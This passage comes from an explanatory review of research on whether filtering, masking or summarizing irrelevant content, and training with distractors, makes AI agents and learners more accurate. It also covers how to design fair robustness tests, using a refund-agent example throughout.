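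## Does removing irrelevant content help?

Removing irrelevant content usually makes an agent cheaper to run and sometimes makes it more successful. Measured gains in success range from about one percentage point on coding tasks to about 20 on an expense-report task, though some of the biggest gains probably have other causes too. A poor filter can do more harm than the irrelevant content. In one test, an agent's success rate fell from 55% to 13% when it was given only the 30 tools that best matched the request.

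### A rule that suits teachers

Richard Mayer, who ran the lightning experiments with Harp, recommends removing anything from a lesson that doesn't serve its goal. He calls this the coherence principle. The advice is worth following even if seductive details do little harm on average, because the explanation of lightning loses nothing when the details about swimmers are removed.

A teacher can apply the principle because she knows how lightning forms and what she wants the class to learn. But an agent often has to judge what is relevant before it knows the answer, for example, when it searches a log for the cause of a crash.

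System 2 Attention, which Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar of Meta introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to automate the rule. The model first rewrote its input without the irrelevant parts, then answered from the rewritten version. This improved its answers to math problems that contained an added irrelevant sentence. But a math problem includes its question, which the model could use to decide what was relevant.

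Newer methods remove content before the tool call, before the model reads the output, or some steps later. Waiting gives more evidence about what matters, but by then the agent has already read the irrelevant content and may have acted on it. For example, if the toaster led the agent to issue a wrong refund at step 3, deleting the toaster from the history at step 10 won't reverse the refund.

### Asking for less

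The simplest method is to request less. If the shop's lookup tool accepts an order number and returns only that order, an agent given the number 4417 never sees the toaster. This needs no extra model and costs nothing to run. It doesn't work when the customer asks about "the kitchen thing that came on Tuesday", because the agent needs the list of orders to find out which one that is.

A search tool can reduce irrelevant content by returning fewer and shorter passages. *CORE* (2026) tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions about a fixed collection of documents. The agent answered 62.6% of the questions when the search only ranked passages by similarity, and 70.8% when it reranked the candidates and returned snippets from the best ones. Some of that gain may come from finding better passages rather than leaving out poor ones.

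Agents in the same study often answered correctly without retrieving every relevant document. Losing a needed page therefore matters less when another page supports the same answer. Losing part of a customer record is riskier because the kettle's price may appear there only once.

### Filtering an output before the agent reads it

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Pruner*, built a filter for coding agents, which spent 76% of their tokens on reading files and directories. It works like this:

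1. The agent runs a command to read or search files and attaches a question, such as how the program handles authentication.
2. A small model scores each token of the output for relevance to that question.
3. The software averages the scores over each line and keeps the lines above a threshold.
4. The agent receives only those lines. If it attached no question, it receives everything.

The researchers tested the filter on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 353 without the filter and 360 with it, and GLM-4.6 solved 277 without it and 283 with it. Gains that small could easily be luck, but the cost per task fell by 27% for Claude and 36% for GLM.

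On questions about code, GLM-4.6 took 29% to 41% more steps with the filter, and its answers scored slightly lower for two of the three projects. It tended to open more files before answering, possibly because the filter had removed lines it needed.

*Context Pruning for Coding Agents via Multi-Rubric Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes how this kind of filter can favor dense blocks of code and lose the surrounding lines that a reader needs to interpret them. In the refund record, that would be like keeping "$38, delivered, paid by Visa" and deleting "Order 4417: kettle".

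Models can learn to filter tool outputs. *Squeez* (2026) introduced 11,477 examples in which a model has to pick out the smallest useful block of a tool output, and a small model trained on this task did much better than larger models that weren't trained on it. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) predicts which lines matter from the agent's own internal state as it reads, so it doesn't need a separate model. This raised one model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 3.8%. The agent's internal state may carry this information because attention heads partly select by relevance, as Kukreja and colleagues found.

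### Clearing old outputs

Another method, called masking, replaces old tool outputs with a short note that the output was removed. The agent's reasoning and tool calls stay in the context, so it can still see that it looked up the customer and can repeat the lookup.

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared masking with summarizing on SWE-bench Verified. Both methods left the last ten turns intact. The table gives the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue:

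| Model | Everything kept | Old outputs masked | Old turns summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

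Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five set-ups. Success barely changed in most of them, but Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode lost 4 points with masking and 9 with summaries. Keeping ten turns suited one harness, but in another, OpenHands, it made performance much worse. Masking matched summarizing there only after the researchers tuned the number of turns to keep.

Search agents gain more. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, tested seven ways of managing the context. Keeping only the tool outputs from the last three turns raised GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 65.6% to 80.2%, and Qwen3.5's from 72.0% to 78.3%.

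But both agents made about twice as many tool calls. Agents with a long record of failed searches tend to give up or settle for a doubtful answer, and telling them to continue made almost no difference. Clearing the record made them search for longer. Xia and colleagues therefore treat these methods as a way to use more computation on a question. On benchmarks where agents seldom gave up, running an ordinary agent several times and discarding its doubtful answers worked as well as these methods or better with the same number of tool calls.

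Other search agents show the same trade-off. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) wipes all old tool results once the context gets too long and restarts from the question, which added about 10 points on both the English and Chinese versions of a search benchmark. With the same method, the agent in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reached 66.0% on a sample of 200 questions, taking 302 steps. *GLM-5* (2026) combines wiping with masking and reports better scores than wiping alone at every budget. These gains are real, but a failed search differs somewhat from an irrelevant one because the agent can learn from it where not to look, and it may do harm mainly by discouraging the agent.

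### Summarizing the history

A summary can preserve a needed fact that masking would delete. The best example is an expense agent at Microsoft, whose work is much like the refund agent's. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, had GPT-5 copy the lines of 50 hotel bills into accounting software until nothing remained unallocated. Every tool response contained a snapshot of the whole form, up to 3,000 tokens long. These are averages over five runs:

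| Context | Bills completed | Tokens | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 14.6 |
| Last five tool calls | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 5.4 |
| Last five tool calls and a summary | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 5.8 |

Five tool calls cover about two lines of a bill, and the median bill had eight lines. Without a summary, the agent could easily lose track of what it had already entered, especially when a bill listed "Hotel Tax" twice with different amounts. The summary recorded its earlier entries with almost no overhead. Not all of the improvement comes from removing irrelevant text, though. An old snapshot of a form is out of date, so an agent that reads it may act on a balance that has since changed.

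Summaries did less well in *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which tested different ways of shortening the context in nearly 35,000 runs of coding and command-line agents. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5 solved 53.0% of tasks with the full history and 53.7% when the software cleared old tool outputs. It solved only 42.0% when a model summarized the whole history instead, although summarizing saved about as many tokens as clearing.

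Clearing the tool outputs before summarizing raised success by 8 to 10 points for all three models. Clutter may distract the summarizer too, or the shorter history may have needed fewer summaries.

A method that suits one model can harm another. Clearing old outputs after every step, instead of only when the context grew too long, lowered Devstral's score by 14 points and made little difference to the other two models. On command-line tasks, 11 of the 12 methods lowered Qwen3.5's success by 5 to 13 points. Satish and colleagues suspect that a coding agent can reread the code to recover lost information, while a command-line agent depends more on earlier results.

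Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found that summaries can also make it harder for an agent to track where it is in a task. They used simulated apps whose data an agent could always look up again. Dropping the oldest text worked as well as summarizing it, except when the context was extremely short. In that case, summarizing scored 72.8% and dropping scored 42.2%.

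However, when a task was ready to end, the agent stopped in 45% of samples with a summary and 67% with the full history. If a summary of the refund conversation left out the completed refund, an agent could try the refund again.

### Costs that success rates hide

An agent can finish nearly as many tasks as before while failing some it used to solve. With one mixture of clearing and summarizing, Satish and colleagues' agent solved 52 of 100 tasks instead of 53, having gained seven and lost eight. The total hides this over-filtering, which still harms a customer whose refund now fails.

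Compressing an agent's context can also make it less reliable at tasks it can still solve. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 solved some tasks every time with the full history but occasionally failed at them with compressed context.

Agents that lose information often fetch it again. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, cut the history to a fifth of its length in a planning task. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of tasks with the full history and 85% with the shortened one, a difference well within chance, but its lookups rose from 21 to 64. A summary of the same length that kept the important facts avoided most of the extra lookups. In a simulated household, where the agent could see what it needed by looking around, the cut caused no such increase.

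Shortening the context doesn't always reduce the bill. Providers typically charge about a tenth of the normal price for unchanged text that the model has just processed, so a history of 100,000 tokens may cost as much as 10,000 new ones. If deleting something near the start leaves 40,000 tokens that the model must process again, that step costs four times as much. Later steps are cheaper, so a developer saves money by deleting rarely and in large blocks. In Satish and colleagues' coding tests, clearing outputs at every step cut the cost of running Qwen3.5 by only 5%, while clearing them only when the context grew long cut it by 29%.

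### Showing fewer tools

Tool descriptions also take up context, and an agent may have hundreds of tools. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 47 tasks in simulated apps and gradually increased the number of irrelevant tools. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did much worse once they had more than 300 tools. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely kept their scores, so these newer models had less to gain from a shorter list.

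Shortening the list did them serious harm. The researchers used a standard search method to pick the tools whose descriptions best matched the request, and measured the share of tasks completed:

| Tools shown | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All, more than 300 | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| 60 best matches | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| 30 best matches | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| Agent searches for tools as it works | 36.9% | 25.5% |

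The likely reason is that many tasks need tools the request doesn't mention. To send a message, an agent might first have to find the recipient's ID and unblock the contact. A tool for unblocking contacts doesn't sound much like "send Anna a message", so the search leaves it out. Letting the agent search again when it got stuck recovered part of the loss.

*ToolMenuBench* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) gave seven models office tasks with 25, 100 or 250 tools, and tested filters that use more than resemblance to choose which tools to show. Agents that saw every tool completed 32.1% of the tasks. Agents that saw the five best keyword matches completed 22.1%. Those that saw only tools that could run at that moment completed 24.0%, even though this filter removed about four-fifths of the list. A filter that showed only the tool needed next raised completion to 85.7% and cut token use by 98%.

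That last result is closer to an upper limit than to what a developer can expect. The filter relied on the researchers' exact description of what each tool requires and produces, and it showed the agent an average of one tool at a time, so it had in effect already made most of the decisions. The paper also tests six kinds of distractor, such as near-duplicates of the right tool and tools that would be useful only later. Success rates with the same filter ranged from 84.4% to 90.6% across the six kinds, but the published comparison leaves out the other filters' scores. It therefore shows that the filter works with every kind, but not which kind most harms an agent without the filter.

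Removing the wrong tool can even make an agent do more work. *SHarP* (2026) describes an agent that lost the tool for submitting its answer and kept working after it had found the answer. Another agent lost the component that selected relevant passages, so it had to summarize everything it had collected.

### When the customer mentions a second order

Suppose the shop adds a filter that keeps only the order the customer has quoted. A customer asks for a refund on order 4417, the filter deletes the records for the toaster and the lamp, and the agent correctly refunds $38. The customer then writes, "If the toaster went on the same card, please refund that too." The toaster's price and payment method are now relevant, which could not have been predicted at the time of the lookup.

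A good agent would look up the account again and refund the $52, at the cost of one more call. A worse one would report that there is no toaster. The effect on the shop depends on how often each happens. Suppose that a share m of requests turn out to concern a second order, and that the agent notices the gap and recovers in a share r of those cases. With the 90% and 75% success rates used earlier:

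success with the filter = 90% × (1 − m × (1 − r))

If the agent never recovers, the filter helps only when fewer than one in six requests concern a second order. If the agent recovers half the time, that limit rises to one in three. The shop could make recovery more likely by having the filter leave a line such as "2 other orders not shown", which gives the agent a reason to look again.

### How well prediction 5 holds up

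Strong evidence supports the warning in prediction 5 that removing content stops helping when needed content is removed too. Losing necessary tools lowered Gemini 3 Flash's performance far more than having 300 superfluous ones did, and several ways of shortening the history reduced token use but also lowered success.

The evidence that removing irrelevant content helps is weaker than it seems. Masking and summarizing select text mainly by age, and their benefits may come from longer searches or from removing outdated information. SWE-Pruner selects by relevance, but it solved only six or seven more tasks out of 500.

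Lee and colleagues are more pessimistic, because none of the three methods they tried noticeably restored the performance lost to distractors. The methods repeatedly revise the prompt, keep notes in an outside memory or organize the context into a playbook. They often removed only some of the noise and sometimes discarded information the task needed. A language model does the editing in all three, so the distractors can mislead it too. But these methods rework instructions and notes rather than filter each tool output, so their failure is weak evidence against masking or a trained filter.

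A perfect filter could restore exactly the performance that agents lose to distractors, and on-topic distractors usually reduce performance the most. Filtering can therefore help most when the irrelevant text resembles the task, but that is also when filters are most likely to delete relevant text.

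## Can people and models be trained to judge relevance?

Language models can learn to ignore irrelevant information if their training includes examples of it. In one experiment, such training raised a small model's score on math problems with distractors from 36% to 78%, without lowering its score on ordinary problems. Training with noisy tools has also made agents more robust, though perhaps not by improving their judgment of relevance. Schools teach children to select information too, but most trials of this teaching measure general skill at word problems. There is little evidence on whether the benefits extend to unfamiliar kinds of distractors.

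### Teaching children which quantities a problem needs

Schema instruction teaches children to recognize a few common types of word problem and the quantities each involves. Hardy, Powell and Saglam-Ak (2026), in *Implementing Schema Instruction to Support Young Children With Word Problems*, give an example with an irrelevant number. Maelia is taking three classes. She has 17 pages to read for one of them and has read 13. How many more does she need to read? A child who follows the keyword "more" might add 17 and 13. A child who knows the type called Total can see that the 17 pages consist of pages read and pages left, so finding the pages left requires only the total and the pages read, not the number of classes.

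Hardy and colleagues reviewed 13 experiments with about 2,100 first- and second-graders and found that schema instruction improved word-problem performance overall. They also cite a meta-analysis of 21 studies, mostly of older children, in which the benefit was g = 1.57 on tests similar to the lessons and 1.09 on less similar tests.

Schemas should help less with on-topic distractors. If Maelia had also read 9 pages for another class, either 13 or 9 could be the part already read, and knowing the type of problem wouldn't settle which to subtract. Marzano Research's *Summary of Recommendation 4 from the WWC practice guide* (2022) addresses that choice more directly. It recommends that teachers show students explicitly that some information in a problem may not matter, and have them explain why a particular piece matters.

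One course made irrelevant sentences a regular part of practice. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, describes its 20 half-hour lessons, which were based on textbook problems. The first five lessons had no irrelevant sentences and the last five had four. After reading a problem aloud, the tutor asked the children to identify the question and the information they did and didn't need. But all four versions of the course used problems with irrelevant sentences, so comparing them can't show how much those sentences contributed.

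Studies like this can also be small. The Institute's review of Swanson (2014), *Does Cognitive Strategy Training on Word Problems Compensate for Working Memory Capacity*, gives the randomized trial its highest rating for design, but the review covers only 29 third-graders. A two-group comparison of that size can reliably detect only a benefit of about one standard deviation or more.

Myers and colleagues pooled 52 studies, which makes up for the small size of individual studies, and found a large benefit (g = 1.01). But that benefit is for word-problem performance in general. A child could improve that much by calculating or reading better and still use every number in the problem.

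Low and Over measured the ability to judge relevance more directly in *Text Editing of Algebraic Word Problems* (1990). They asked tenth-graders to sort algebra problems into those with sufficient, missing or irrelevant information. Students who sorted well also tended to remember the problems better and to have more general mathematical ability, even after allowing for verbal ability. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching students to sort problems would help them solve them. But sorting would be a sensible exercise, because a student who always assumes some information is irrelevant would get the problems with missing information wrong.

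### What people learn from practice alone

People may also learn to ignore irrelevant material without being taught to. Rop, van Wermeskerken and colleagues (2016), in *Task Experience as a Boundary Condition for the Negative Effects*, had 166 adults learn 15 words from an artificial language. For example, "ifra" means to polish or scrape with sandpaper. One group saw a picture of the right action with each word, another saw a picture of a different action, and a third saw no pictures. A test followed every five words:

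| Picture | First five words | Next five | Last five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | 3.15 | 3.21 | 3.14 |
| Different action | 2.51 | 3.17 | 3.13 |
| None | 2.77 | 3.65 | 3.51 |

The group with misleading pictures started behind the group with helpful ones and then caught up. Rop and colleagues suggest that people had learned to ignore the misleading pictures. However, the group without pictures improved even more, so much of the gain could come from getting used to the test. The group with misleading pictures never differed statistically significantly from the group without pictures, and the average gap between these two groups was no smaller at the end than at the start.

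Their eye-tracking experiment is better evidence. As students gained experience, they looked less at the pictures, and the decline was steeper for misleading pictures than for helpful ones. In a follow-up, *With task experience students learn to ignore the content*, Rop, Verkoeijen and van Gog (2017) moved the misleading pictures after some practice. Students' recall did not suffer, so they had apparently not just learned to avoid one part of the screen. In *Effects of Task Experience and Layout on Learning from Text and Pictures*, Rop, Schüler and colleagues (2018) also found that students paid less attention to unnecessary text over time, although the text had done no reliable harm in the first place.

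Some people do not learn from practice. The 2016 study excluded five people who answered every time with a word for the picture, such as "wrench" for "ifra". Practice on 15 words did not stop these intrusion errors.

The task was also easier than judging relevance usually is. Every picture the misled group saw was useless, so the group could decide once to ignore all the pictures. A refund agent could likewise ignore loyalty points every time, but the toaster is irrelevant to some requests and essential to others.

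### Three ways to train a model

Developers can use irrelevant text in training in at least three ways. The simplest is **imitation**. Developers give the model a problem with distractors and a correct solution that leaves them out, and training makes each token of that solution more likely. For the refund agent, the problem would be the full customer record and the solution the refund call with order number 4417, amount $38 and payment method Visa.

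With **answer rewards**, the model makes several attempts of its own and a program or another model scores them. A common method compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the agent attempts the same refund three times and pays $38, $52 and $114. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, which gives advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Training then makes the first attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all three attempts are right or all three are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

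A model can earn an answer reward through luck rather than good selection. An agent that always refunds the first order in the record would earn the full reward whenever the kettle came first. **Source rewards** are meant to fix this by also requiring the model to quote or paraphrase the useful information. The model earns an extra reward if this matches the useful source, which the trainers know because they put it there. After training, the model doesn't need anyone to point out the useful source, which is an advantage over labels and filters that have to identify the relevant text every time.

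### Practice with many distractors

Yang and colleagues tested imitation with GSM-DC, the benchmark that generates math problems from graphs. They trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. Each copy saw problems with no distractors, a few, a moderate number, many, or a mixture. The table gives the share of test problems on which every step was correct:

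| Distractors in training | Test with distractors | Test without distractors | Longer problems with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% | 13.2% |
| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% | 6.9% |
| Moderate | 65.8% | 69.4% | 7.2% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% | 18.6% |
| Mixture | 73.2% | 78.1% | 15.3% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled the score on problems that contained them, without lowering the score on clean problems. Training with fewer distractors helped less and lowered the score on clean problems by 13 to 15 points. It is unclear why fewer distractors would do more harm, so that part of the result needs repeating, preferably with a larger model.

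Yang and colleagues concluded that difficulty matters more than variety in training, because the copy of the model trained on many distractors beat the one trained on a mixture. But the mixture varied only in how intense the distraction was. Every distractor was a sentence about the number of some kind of shop, so the experiment didn't test whether practice with different kinds of irrelevant information helps.

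The benefit also shrank as problems got longer than those in training. On 16-step problems, a model trained with distractors solved 33.3%, and one trained without them solved 22.0%. On 22-step problems, they solved 6.3% and 6.0%, respectively.

To improve on this, the researchers added a guided search. The solver proposes several possible next steps, a second model scores each partial solution, and the search continues from the best ones. The researchers had trained the scoring model on solutions with irrelevant quantities and arithmetic mistakes inserted, so it could recognize both.

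On the longer problems, the search raised the best copy's score from 18.6% to 24.2%. The copy trained with a moderate number of distractors gained the most, 6.3 points. On problems of familiar length, the search raised the score of the copy trained on clean problems only from 35.9% to 36.4%, possibly because it can only choose among the steps the solver proposes and can't help much if they are all wrong.

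### Rewarding the right source

Lee and colleagues compared all three kinds of training on a much wider range of tasks. Their training set, NoisyInstruct, covers math, coding, science, conversation and other subjects. Each question comes with a distractor, a helpful document, both or neither. The distractors are of the same three kinds as those in their test, NoisyBench.

For Qwen3-4B with random documents, they report that imitation lowered the average score by 40.6%, answer rewards raised it by 6.8%, and adding a source reward raised it by 55.4%. These are harmonic means, which give low scores extra weight, and the last figure also seems to be a mistake. The 11 scores behind it have a harmonic mean of 44.6 rather than the published 55.5, which makes the gain 25%. Ordinary averages of the published scores are easier to interpret:

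| Training of Qwen3-4B | Random documents | Random chats | On-topic distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 43.0 | 34.4 |
| Imitation | 31.9 | 25.9 | 25.2 |
| Answer rewards | 47.7 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Answer and source rewards | 51.0 | 47.5 | 42.9 |

The source reward still gives the best results, but it adds only two or three points to what answer rewards achieve. The larger Qwen3-30B gained about two points from the two rewards together, with any of the three kinds of text.

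The source reward did even less on the tasks that most resemble an agent's work. Averaged over the three kinds of text, Qwen3-4B's score in the simulated shop rose from 27.0 to 35.3 with answer rewards and was 34.8 when the source reward was added. On the airline tasks, its score rose from 33.0 to 37.8 with answer rewards and was 38.4 with both. Quoting a useful document may be better practice for answering questions than for choosing the right order and carrying out a refund.

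Imitation did badly here but very well on GSM-DC. Lee and colleagues blame forgetting, in which training on new examples damages skills the model already had. GSM-DC would reveal little forgetting because it tests a model only on the kind of problem it has just practiced. Imitation did not always fail in Lee and colleagues' results, either. With random documents, it raised the arithmetic mean of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's scores from 36.2 to 41.3. The published harmonic mean fell by 23%, largely because the model's already low score on the shop tasks dropped from 1.7 to 1.1.

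The comparison also lacks a model trained with the same rewards on clean questions only. Training with both rewards raised scores even on tests without distractors, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning in general. But Lee and colleagues report that the share of the model's reasoning that followed distractors fell during training with the source reward, which suggests that better selection of relevant information explains at least part of the gain.

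### Training agents in noisy environments

Chen, Cai and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Learning to Act under Noise* (May 2026). They trained two Qwen3 models as agents with answer rewards, either in clean environments or in a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The noise included vague or rambling users, failed tool calls, and outputs that were incomplete, misleading or padded with unnecessary details.

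The NoisyAgent method starts with clean environments. It runs each task many times, adds noise to some runs and compares success rates with and without noise. When noise lowers success by less than five percentage points, the method makes the noise more frequent and more severe, but it always keeps at least half the runs clean.

On delivery tasks with noise, the smaller model's score rose from 11.8% to 21.5% with this gradual training. When every training run was noisy, it reached only 13.3%, less than the 16.0% it reached after training without any noise. This may be because an agent that nearly always fails has few successful attempts to learn from.

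The published results cover six kinds of task, including shop, airline and delivery work. These are averages over all six:

| Model and training | Clean test | Noisy test | Share of score lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.3% | 14.9% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, clean | 28.6% | 22.1% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed | 29.9% | 25.9% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 28.7% | 21.5% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B, clean | 35.9% | 27.5% | 24% |
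| Qwen3-32B, mixed | 37.7% | 32.1% | 15% |

Clean training improved the agents, but they still lost about the same share of their score to noise. Mixed training cut that share to about 15% and also slightly improved their clean scores.

We can't tell how much of the improvement involved irrelevant content, because redundant output was only one of four kinds of tool noise and there is no separate result for it. Redundant output was also one of the mildest kinds in AgentNoiseBench, the source of the noisy tests.

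Chen and colleagues' example also suggests that training taught the agent to finish tasks, which is a different skill from selecting the right information. A customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse, and some tool calls fail along the way. The untrained agent finds both orders and gets the customer's confirmation, but then starts recommending desk lamps and never books the return. The trained agent books it at once. In 78% of the 23 shop tasks that only the trained agent completed, the untrained agent similarly gathered the right information and then failed to act on it.

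### Unfamiliar distractors and clean tasks

Nearly all these experiments tested models on the same kinds of distractor they were trained on. Lee and colleagues used the same method to produce their training and test texts, though they checked that the two were not too similar. In GSM-DC, the problems described as "out of distribution" are longer but contain the same kinds of sentences. Chen and colleagues trained and tested with the same categories of noise, and an appendix lists the test benchmarks among the sources of training tasks.

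There is some evidence that training transfers to distractors that differ in length or number. Lee and colleagues limited prompts in reward training to 4,096 tokens, but most of the distractors in their test exceeded 12,000, so the gains held on much longer inputs. In GSM-DC, the copy of the model trained on many distractors scored 76% to 79% at every distractor level. The copy trained on a few scored 67% on problems with few distractors and 61% on problems with many.

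Transferring a trained skill to a new setting may be harder. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, trained a small agent to recover from tool failures in a simulated shop. Its success rate on new shop tasks with failures rose from 20.1% to 26.4%. With no further training, it gained only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool use. Recovering from a failed call is a different skill from ignoring irrelevant output, but it seems at least as general, so these small gains are a reason for modest expectations of relevance training.

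Training seems to do little harm to clean performance when it is done well. Clean scores held steady or rose in GSM-DC with many distractors, in NoisyAgent and with Lee and colleagues' source reward. Clean tests partly check for over-filtering, because an agent that had learned to discard too much would fail them. But they wouldn't catch an agent that discards too much only when the record is long and cluttered. People may face a similar risk. Rop's students also looked less at the helpful pictures as they gained experience, and moving those pictures did impair their learning.

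### Does clean practice create the habit?

Prediction 6 was that solvers trained only on tasks where all the information is relevant will try to use everything they are given, and that practice in judging relevance will correct this. GSM-DC ran something close to the proposed test by training copies of one model on problems with or without distractors. The copy trained without distractors and the copy trained with many both solved about 82% of distractor-free problems. When the test problems included distractors, the first copy fell to 36%, while the second fell only to 78%.

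The clean-trained copy had trained on thousands of problems in which every sentence was needed, like pupils whose textbooks contain no surplus numbers. In most of the problems with distractors, it used the wrong set of quantities. That supports the prediction, although some of those solutions may have left out a necessary quantity instead of adding an unnecessary one.

Chen and colleagues' agents didn't show the same weakness. After clean training, noise lowered their scores by the same proportion as before, or slightly less. This could be because they learned from rewards instead of copying solutions, or because even a "clean" customer record usually contains details that the task doesn't require. Clean training may also have made them worse at ignoring irrelevant content but better at handling failed calls, and the combined score wouldn't separate the two effects.

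The evidence that practice corrects the habit is stronger, but only for distractors like those in the practice. For children, this prediction is still mostly a reasonable guess. To test it directly, researchers could give two classes the same lessons, include surplus numbers in only one class's exercises, and then test both classes on problems with a new kind of surplus information.

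## How should agents be tested for robustness to irrelevant content?

A fair test gives an agent the same task alone, with neutral text added, and with a distractor as long as the neutral text. It also includes other tasks that require the distractor's content, since an agent could otherwise score well by ignoring too much. Agents' scores vary so much from run to run that measuring a loss of a few points takes many runs.

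The refund task would have four versions:

| Version | Request | Record | Correct refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Refund the kettle | Kettle | $38 |
| Neutral text | Refund the kettle | Kettle, plus unrelated text as long as the toaster entry | $38 |
| Distractor | Refund the kettle | Kettle and toaster | $38 |
| Twin | Refund my most expensive order | Kettle and toaster | $52 |

### Check that the added text is irrelevant

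The first step is the removal test. In a simulated shop, a tester can work out the correct final state of the database with the toaster in the record and again without it. If the two states differ, the toaster isn't a distractor.

Someone who hasn't seen the intended answer should then solve the version with the distractor, because on-topic text can easily make a request ambiguous. Suppose the customer wants a refund on "the kitchen thing that came on Tuesday", and the added toaster also came on Tuesday. The agent should now ask which item the customer means, so the toaster has changed the correct response.

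*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) shows how much this check matters. Small models had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text. When similar statements filled the rest of the text, one model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%, but some of those statements gave a different code for the river. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no statement contradicted the right one, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Most of the harm therefore came from contradictions, which fail the removal test.

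A language model can do some of the checking. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read each on-topic passage and discard any that contained the answer, even in different words. Xu and colleagues had a second model check every altered task, and regenerated those that failed the check. Distractors can mislead the checking model too, so a person should still look at a sample.

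### Separate distraction from length

Adding the toaster makes the record longer as well as more distracting, and length alone may reduce accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put filler between the facts of a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

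Even blank space could cause errors. In one example, a model was given x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces. It worked out that x2 was 100, then concluded that it had no value for x2 and couldn't find x3. The effect varied between models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems, while a Gemini model gained 6.

Du and colleagues also hid the filler from the model but still counted its positions, so the question stayed equally far from the facts. Accuracy fell again, which they took as evidence that length alone lowers accuracy. Liu disputes this. In the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered one model's score by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all. Models don't normally encounter such gaps in positions during training, so the gap may have caused the drop.

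The choice of filler also mattered when Liu gave a small model multiple-choice questions:

| Filler, about 4,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden from the model | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

A tester who used spaces as the control would conclude that length was very harmful, and might miss harm from the distractors. Readable text in the same position is a better control. Using at least two kinds, such as unrelated paragraphs and a repeated sentence, would help in case one has an odd effect of its own.

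Length can matter even when the filler is readable. Gao and colleagues started with about 131,000 tokens of passages and removed either the on-topic distractors or the random passages. Down to 47,000 tokens, both methods improved the answers by nearly the same amount. Removing on-topic distractors did better only when almost none were left. A tester who removed only those distractors would have credited most of the gain to their absence, when removing random passages would have given much the same result.

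These were mostly small or older models, and newer ones may do better. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% whether the input had 200,000 tokens or 922,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell from 71% to 60%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The control is still needed, because an 11-point loss would matter if it were real.

For agents, the form of the text may matter as well as its length. *AgentLongBench* (2026) found that models did worse when the answer was in dense tool logs, even when the total length was the same. So if the distractor looks like a tool output, with fields and values, the neutral control should too.

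Neutral text is also irrelevant content, so the control can't perfectly isolate the effect of length. Comparing the clean and neutral versions measures the harm from adding any text, and comparing the neutral and distractor versions measures the further harm from the distractor text in particular.

### Rotate and pretest the distractors

Each distractor should appear with several tasks, and each task with several distractors. If the toaster appeared only in vague requests and the loyalty points only in precise ones, the toaster would look more harmful than it is. The first studies of how adults handle surplus numbers in word problems had this weakness, because each condition seems to have used its own stories.

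The tester should also find out in advance how relevant each distractor seems. Raters could see the request and one line of the record, and judge how likely the agent is to need that line. The raters in *Inconsistent seduction* had to put a quarter of the sentences at each of four levels, so they couldn't call everything important. That procedure could be adapted here. The agent could rate the lines too, in separate runs, so that the ratings don't influence how it handles the refund.

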